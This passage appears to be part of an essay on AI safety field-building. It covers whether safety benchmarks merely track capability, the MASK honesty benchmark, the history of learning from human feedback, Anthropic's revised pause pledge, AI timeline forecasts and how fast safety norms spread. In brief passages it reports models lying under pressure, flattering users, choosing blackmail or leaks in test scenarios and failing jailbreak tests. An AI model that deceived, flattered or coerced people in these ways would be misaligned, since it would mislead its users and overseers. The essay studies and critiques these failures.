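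| TAP | Resists jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The 12 ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench correlate with general ability at least as strongly as the ability tests do with each other on average. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with general ability. The team had helped create benchmarks with very different results, including ETHICS, so it wasn't simply promoting its own work.

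Calibration shows how a measure can go wrong. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. If a model always states the same confidence c in its chosen answer and is right with frequency a, a simplified version of the score is:

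(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first term of the Brier score measures calibration, and the second shrinks as a model that is usually right becomes more accurate. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 60 per cent confidence gets 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but reports 99 per cent confidence gets 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets the better score. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure that keeps only the calibration term.

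The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy stays fixed. But Ren, Basart and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to such rules of use. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that its creators meant only for comparison, since a model can answer them by reading carefully. Google DeepMind still reported results on those questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models. This is fairly direct evidence of lost content, because the test spread intact but without its creators' instructions for using it.

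The correlations show where safety-washing would be easy, but they don't establish that companies mean to deceive anyone. Finding out how often safety-washing happens would require checking which benchmarks companies choose to publish and what they claim about the results.

### Honesty as a test of the inference

Ren, Basart and colleagues argue from the correlations that if a benchmark properly captures a safety property and its scores rise with capability, better models will probably fix the problem and safety researchers should work on something else. This conclusion depends on the benchmark properly capturing the property, and they acknowledge in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work on the Alignment Forum, that a benchmark with a high correlation may fail to do so.

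Developers had often treated TruthfulQA as a test of honesty, for example, and its correlation with capability might suggest that larger models will be honest without special effort. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from knowledge. They first gave a model a reason to say something false, such as an instruction to write publicity for a client with something to hide. They then asked it about the same fact three times in neutral terms to find out what it believed. They counted its statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief, whether or not the belief was correct.

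Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3 per cent with accuracy and −59.9 per cent with honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. A researcher who had stopped working on honesty because of TruthfulQA would have abandoned a problem that larger models did not solve. The exact figures are less certain, since an automated judge agreed with human labels only 86.4 per cent of the time. Evasive answers didn't count as lies, so a model could improve its score by dodging questions.

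A low correlation with capabilities does not guarantee that a benchmark is good either, because random scores would also have a low correlation. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data and found that many of the benchmarks with low capability correlations also correlated very little with one another, except for three sets of jailbreaks. Safety may consist of many separate properties, or some of the tests may be noisy.

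A strongly negative correlation can also reflect general ability. WMDP's is −87.5 per cent because it tests dangerous knowledge and reverses the score. Companies can't use it for safety-washing by training a bigger model, but until someone deliberately removes the dangerous knowledge, it measures little that an ordinary biology exam would not.

The sample is also small. Even with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 30 per cent could reflect a true value anywhere from about −10 to 62 per cent, and these models weren't independent, since eight came from the Qwen 1.5 family. A reader of the Alignment Forum summary also pointed out that correlation ignores the size of the gain. If the best model scores only one point more than the worst, developers have little to advertise, even if the correlation is perfect.

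### Newer models and a review of 210 benchmarks

The original study used models released by mid-2024. Later studies cover newer models, though none repeats the original set of benchmarks. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. Users rated Gemini 2.5 Pro highly, but it was among the models most prone to unsafe choices, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much less prone to them.

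*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model did better on a general knowledge test (a correlation of −0.47). After the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages, the correlation shrank to −0.03. A raw correlation can therefore come from other differences between models, such as how much safety training each company does.

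In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, which use software tools as well as answering questions. Models' general knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, and −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40. Two safety benchmarks also appeared to trade off against each other in the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

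They found flaws that have nothing to do with capability. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches everything and is right 52.7 per cent of the time, so it scores:

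F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models tested. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of the 18 models in the main comparison, but it was also one of the weakest models on a test of scientific knowledge, so incompetence may explain some of its score.

The newer results generally support the claim that safety scores can vary independently of capability, and that researchers have to check each benchmark. They don't show that the field has stopped using poor benchmarks.

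In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the design of 210 benchmarks by hand and found that 81 per cent tested only risks that researchers already knew about. For 79 per cent, the main result was a pass or failure rate. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. About two-thirds tested a single exchange with a model, although people often use models over long conversations.

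A pass rate also leaves out how often a situation arises. The reviewers suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real conversations that contain the request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests in a self-harm category and 84.8 per cent in a sexual content category. Such requests made up about 0.05 and 5.93 per cent, respectively, of a sample of real conversations. Failures would therefore occur in about 1 in 90,000 conversations for self-harm (0.022 × 0.0005) and 1 in 110 for sexual content (0.152 × 0.0593). (The paper gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) Sexual content failures would be roughly 800 times as common, though a self-harm failure may well be more serious.

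Yu and colleagues compare this with the history of fairness research, where measures spread because they suited scholars, companies, campaigners and journalists, but confined the debate to narrow technical terms. Safety benchmarks could spread and narrow debate in the same way. But many of the gaps they found are ordinary limits of a young science, and the review doesn't show that earlier benchmarks were better. Demonstrating dilution would require comparing benchmarks from different years.

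### Learning from human feedback

At least one idea from safety research has become ordinary practice almost everywhere. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train a system without writing down its goal, since a slightly wrong goal may lead to dangerous behaviour. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

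The method trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. If it gives two answers scores of r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If one answer scores a point higher than another, there is a 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer it. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the method is useful because people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one.

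OpenAI applied this to language models, first for tasks such as summarising text. Its 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest model with human feedback used less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT, trained by a similar method, came out in November 2022, and other companies soon sold chatbots trained in much the same way. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list the 2022 paper among the most cited work on controlling AI systems.

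The idea took about five years to go from a safety team's experiment to a mass-market product. Like hybrid corn, it spread because it gave adopters something better to sell.

Critics think this was the main effect. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimated in early 2023 that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He gave most of the credit to human feedback, the only substantial difference he saw between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

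He was replying to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), in which Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano argued that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could tackle harder problems, such as supervising a system whose output people can't judge. He thought RLHF had little effect on the pace of AI, because companies could have got nearly as far by training models to imitate good examples. He also argued that holding the method back might have left people underestimating what models could do, until somebody released those abilities more suddenly. But he rejected the idea that progress on human feedback is automatically progress on alignment.

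OpenAI never released an otherwise identical chatbot trained only on examples, so nobody can say how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, which may explain some of its success. Habryka's figure is a guess, and Christiano was judging his own work. The preference for a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 suggests that the training made a large commercial difference, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of human feedback from that of training on examples.

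The technique has changed less than its purpose. Developers still collect comparisons and train a model to predict them. People tend to prefer competent answers, which helps explain why MT-Bench tracks capability so closely. One criticism, which Ren, Basart and colleagues call "business alignment", is that companies end up fitting models to customers' preferences about tasks such as coding and editing. People can also prefer answers that flatter them. The harder problem Christiano hoped to reach attracts far fewer customers, because it concerns cases where people can't tell which answer is better.

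### A broad or a narrow meaning of "AI safety"

Whether human feedback counts as a success depends partly on what "AI safety" means. Chatbots that produce less abusive text are evidence of success if the term includes everyday harms, but someone who uses it for preventing catastrophe may see only a better product.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh defend the broader use of "safety". They argue that tying the term to existential risk shuts out researchers with other approaches, misleads the public about what the field does, and leads people who doubt the existential arguments to resist safety measures in general. They also see continuity with older engineering. For example, research on controlling agents under constraints resembles control theory, and research on adversarial attacks resembles computer security. On this view, narrowing the term to future catastrophes removed part of its content, which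 a broader meaning restores.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reach a similar conclusion by asking which definition of AI safety would be most useful. They argue that a field's boundaries affect who works together, what researchers read and whom governments treat as experts. If AI safety includes bias and privacy, specialists in those harms should have a place in political discussions of it. Researchers should then compare projects by how much harm they prevent, without first sorting them into safety and ethics.

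*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set much of the field's early technical agenda, described its subject as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. That description covers a cleaning robot breaking a vase as well as a catastrophe. The broad meaning of "AI safety" is therefore not simply a later distortion of a narrow one focused on extinction, although people worried about extinction had been writing about AI for years before 2016.

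The worry about dilution is still reasonable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define safety research by its aim, and a company can easily claim a good aim. Ren, Basart and colleagues propose a stricter test for machine learning research, under which safety work must improve something that general progress would not. Scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, fits the first definition because it aims to prevent harm. It looks doubtful under the second because two datasets commonly used for it had capability correlations of 77.7 and 88.8 per cent, although a better test of oversight than these datasets might give a different result.

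A broad definition of safety needn't hide anything if people name the harm they mean. Others can check the claim "we reduced biased loan decisions", but "we made the model safer" can mean something different to each reader. The risk is greatest when funders or governments count all safety work together, because a large total can conceal how little goes to any one problem. Nobody has yet shown whether funding for work on catastrophic risks falls as the term broadens or rises because the subject becomes more respectable.

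### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Clear wording doesn't guarantee that a norm will last. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. To outsiders, this looked like the start of a norm cascade.

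Anthropic dropped the original pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports.

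Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is the "replacement logic" from the economics of ethics. Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage others to adopt similar rules and prompt governments to act, but governments had moved slowly. Its argument for continuing may be correct, but it also supports what the company would want to do for commercial reasons, and any competitor can use it too.

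The change is strong evidence that this norm had not reached Finnemore and Sikkink's last stage, internalisation. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, and the revision removed it for that situation. Anthropic was also more likely than most companies to keep the norm, since its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and its staff include many safety specialists. A company with less interest in safety would presumably have weakened its pledge sooner.

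One company's decision can't show that all voluntary norms fail under competition. Anthropic kept the parts of its policy that involve testing and reporting, which are much less of a burden than stopping. Developers made a similar choice when they wrote model cards that described training but left out their models' limitations. Anthropic might also have kept a pledge that bound its competitors equally. If so, it believed in the norm but lacked assurance that competitors would follow it.

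One benefit of the old pledge's precision was that journalists and critics could point to the missing sentence and ask the company why it was gone.

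## Whether norms can spread before transformative AI arrives

Adversarial testing took about nine years to reach frontier labs, and secure coding has taken decades. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted that AI systems would probably become better than people at AI research during 2027. If that prediction is right, most people now taking their first course on AI safety will have little chance to influence how companies build those systems. Other forecasters expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, to arrive much later.

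### How long each stage takes

To spread a norm through a course, somebody has to write the course and persuade institutions to offer it. Students then have to take it, gain enough influence to change what their colleagues do, and get the practice into a product. The estimates in the table come from separate cases, because nobody seems to have timed one norm from start to finish.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
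|---|---|---|
| Writing a course and getting it adopted | 3 months (a new online course) | 4 years (modules across a university) |
| Training a cohort | 3 months (a full-time fellowship) | 6 years (a doctorate) |
| Members gaining influence | 1 year (a junior engineer on a team that trains models) | 6 years (a researcher who comes to lead a team) |
| Practice reaching products | 3 months (it goes into the next model) | 5 years (the method needs development) |
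| Total | 1 year 9 months | 21 years |

80,000 Hours describes a residency that helps people launch a field-building project within three months, and it has seen several organisations grow from a pilot to hundreds of participants in a year or two. According to Transformer, researchers in slower sciences such as biology may need a six-year doctorate to get publishable results. Aleksander Mądry published his robustness formula in 2017 and joined OpenAI to lead a team six years later. Human feedback took five years to get from an experiment to ChatGPT. The four-year figure comes from Toronto's ethics modules, and the one-year figure for a junior engineer is a guess.

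In the fast case, everything has to go well. A more typical path might take seven years: one to establish a university course, two for students to complete a master's degree, three for them to gain some standing at a company, and one to get the practice into a model. Even then, only the first graduates have had an effect, and most of the field may still be working as before.

A conference rule can take effect within one submission cycle because it applies to people who are already trained and publishing. That is fast enough for almost any forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, but organisers have had trouble getting authors to do more than add text to their papers, as with the NeurIPS impact statement.

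### What forecasters expect

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the AI Futures Project's new forecast for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They all think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

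The group had expected slower progress only three months earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August that their timelines had shortened only slightly. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent.

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues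 calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's model, the chance of this happening by then had been less than 4 per cent.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter research tasks than the fast forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. He and METR could both be right, since they studied different companies and METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks.

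Anthony (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. According to Manifold's question of the same name, which copies the criteria, a single system must pass a two-hour test in which judges actively try to tell it from a person. The full criteria also require a robot to assemble a model car, so software could transform research before the question resolves. In October 2025, the Metaculus community's estimate was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. The estimate was September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in July, according to Metaculus's own list.

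The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a stricter definition. AI must outperform skilled professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100.

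| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | General AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, June 2026 | Better than professionals at non-physical work | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | It happens before 2100 |

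Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues think AI that automates all white-collar work is about as likely as not to arrive before 2028. The institute's experts were asked about something similar, but their figures imply only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The experts and the Metaculus users gave these forecasts before METR's report, so they may expect earlier dates now.

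Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. But people who predicted 18 months of benchmark scores well may still be wrong about when AI will replace researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds none especially reliable.

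The AI Futures Project also expects faster progress than most people in AI safety do. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most of the community still expects extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. Some company leaders, like the forecasters, have shortened their timelines. Inc. Russia reports that in November Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent.

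### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the length of the delay and the arrival date interact. All its inputs are illustrative. Suppose that 2 per cent of practitioners follow a new norm at the end of 2026, and that adoption follows Rogers's S-shaped curve and reaches 50 per cent seven years later. This is optimistic, since seven years was the estimate for the first graduates to have any effect. The share who follow the norm after t years is then:

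F(t) = 1 / (1 + 49^(1 − t/7))

The 49 is the starting ratio of practitioners who don't follow the norm to those who do (98 to 2). Suppose also that the benefit depends on the share who follow it when transformative AI arrives, and that later adoption is worth nothing.

| Arrival at the end of | Probability | Share of the benefit in time | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
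| 2032 | 35% | 36% | 13% |
| 2050 | 25% | Nearly 100% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | | 39% |

Almost two-thirds of the expected benefit comes from the 2050 date, although it has the lowest probability.

The probabilities assigned to the arrival dates also affect the total more than the other inputs do. With a 70 per cent chance of arrival in 2027, 20 per cent in 2032 and 10 per cent in 2050, the total falls to 20 per cent. With chances of 10, 30 and 60 per cent instead, it rises to 71 per cent. Halving the time that adoption takes to reach 50 per cent gives a total of 60 per cent, and doubling it gives 28 per cent. Starting with 1 per cent of practitioners gives 33 per cent, and starting with 4 per cent gives 47 per cent.

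The speed of adoption matters mainly if transformative AI arrives in 2032, when the share of the benefit ranges from 10 per cent on the slower curve to 94 per cent on the faster one. If it arrives in 2027, the share is only about 3 to 6 per cent, and if it arrives in 2050, the share is at least 94 per cent. Field-builders who can make a norm spread faster therefore have the most to gain if the Metaculus users are about right.

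If a conference rule reached 90 per cent of practitioners in its first year but changed each person's work only a twentieth as much as the full norm would, it would yield 4.5 per cent of the full benefit under all three dates. That is slightly more than the norm would achieve by 2027 and far less than the norm would achieve by 2032.

The assumption that adoption is worthless after transformative AI arrives may be too strong. Zvi distinguishes several deadlines, including when AI reaches a given ability, when people are no longer needed for AI research, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The last deadline matters most for norms. If people still decide how to use a Superhuman AI Researcher for a year or two after a company builds one, engineers who adopt a norm in that time could still make a difference.

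### Shocks and the employees' letter

The smooth curve also leaves out sudden events, and 2026 had several. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, The Indian Express reports, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it.

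Employees who sign a letter about their employer's business probably risk more than researchers who answer an anonymous survey. Still, the leading companies employ several times as many people as signed, and the signatures are evidence of what people say, not of how they build models. Field-building may have contributed if many of the signatories had taken safety courses or fellowships. Testing this would require comparing their backgrounds with those of colleagues who could have signed but didn't.

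At least one practice did change quickly. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Zvi's *AI #197* notes that by early December OpenAI had announced that it would also allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. Amodei had proposed the practice in September, so two leading companies had publicly committed to it in under three months. However, Mother Jones points out that the companies still decide how much access to give, whereas bank examiners are held to strict standards of independence.

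Slowing down has been harder. Amodei made his appeal while METR was collecting data that showed Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". So Anthropic had kept its norm of publishing risk reports, but it took an outside group with access to the company to find that its August report was incomplete.

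A specific company policy can also help outsiders after a shock, because they can compare its terms with the evidence. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In a document for its planned share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares the definition with METR's findings and concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

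A successful norm of slowing down would also give other norms more time to spread. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In the worked example, delaying transformative AI from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 would nearly triple the share of the benefit that comes in time, from 3.4 to 9.8 per cent, though the share would still be small.

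### A few labs and many newcomers

The worked example counts every practitioner equally, but a small number of labs will probably build the first transformative systems. A norm might only need to reach those labs' staff, and the wider field could influence the labs through the people they recruit. If a lab grows by 50 per cent a year and nobody leaves, a third of its staff have been there less than a year, and more than half less than two. Habits that newcomers bring could therefore become common at the lab quite soon.

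But newcomers usually have the least say in how a company trains or releases its models. Howland's work on engineering students suggests that recruits may also adopt a lab's norms more than they change them.

Senior specialists can have more direct influence. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiment with human feedback, now sits on OpenAI's board. In November he said, in a personal capacity, that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Zvi reports that he also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. A board member can raise these concerns directly with executives, but Christiano joined the board nine years after the experiment, and he was already a specialist when he ran it.

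### When AI writes the code

Much of the case for teaching ordinary practitioners assumes that people write the code and design the experiments. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Even so, habits engineers learned for writing code by hand matter less when a model writes most of the code.

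The model's defaults then matter more. If a developer trains a model to write parameterized queries unless told otherwise, the model provides a secure default, much as web frameworks do. A model that has learned to build queries by joining pieces of text could repeat the mistake in thousands of programs. The password experiments suggest that many users wouldn't ask for the safe version. A safety specialist who persuades the few people in charge of a coding model's training could have more effect than a lecturer with thousands of students.

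Even then, people would matter at the labs, because METR found that human researchers remained in control of Anthropic's research and used AI mainly as an assistant. Lifland and colleagues treat "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, as one of the main abilities AI still lacks. Research norms are partly about such choices, for example whether to test a model for dangerous behaviour before trying to improve it. Courses could therefore focus less on coding habits and more on choosing experiments, checking a model's work and deciding when to delay a release. But METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", which would leave people fewer of these choices.

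Research norms may also affect models directly, because developers train them partly on public papers and code. A practice that becomes common in those sources could influence what a model does by default. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is for safety practices, and developers can remove the behavior with further training.

### The value of field-building if time is short

Field-building can still help under short timelines by supplying staff. 80,000 Hours reports that the number of people working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Coefficient Giving, which funds many field-building projects, surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60 per cent named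 a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of career. 80,000 Hours says some vacancies draw hundreds of applicants but only a few suitable ones, so one more good candidate can make a large difference.

Credibility and preparation could matter after an accident, when governments and companies want advice. When the debate over AI-driven research began, METR already had researchers whom Anthropic was willing to let in. According to Transformer, METR's founder and several of its researchers had worked at frontier labs, and it had hired people from funding and recruiting organisations connected with effective altruism. METR could not have assembled that team in the weeks after a crisis. But its team consists of specialists, so its success is better evidence that field-building can recruit specialists than that it can change the habits of ordinary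 practitioners.

People who expect transformative AI in 2027 can reply that direct work gains more from whatever time is left. Suppose a researcher gives up one year of research to run a fellowship. It adds n researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and they become useful d years after it starts. After T years they have contributed n(T − d) years of research, at a cost of one, so the fellowship breaks even when:

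T = d + 1/n

A researcher who spends 2027 on field-building instead of research gives up one year of work. If the field-building yields two extra researchers after a delay of 18 months, it breaks even two years after it starts. With ten extra researchers, it still takes about 19 months, so a better recruiter can't make up for the delay if transformative AI arrives in 2027. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2032, two extra researchers would contribute nine years of work for the one year given up.

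New norms take longer to have an effect than new recruits do, because a new specialist can start work while most colleagues still ignore the norm. Someone confident that transformative AI will arrive in 2027 should therefore usually prefer safety research, work on a model's defaults or a campaign for a slowdown. But Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. A community with many people can prepare for both early and late arrival.

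The choice also depends on what a person would otherwise do. A senior researcher at a lab may give up valuable work to organise a course, whereas a lecturer who already teaches machine learning gives up little by adding a few classes on safety.
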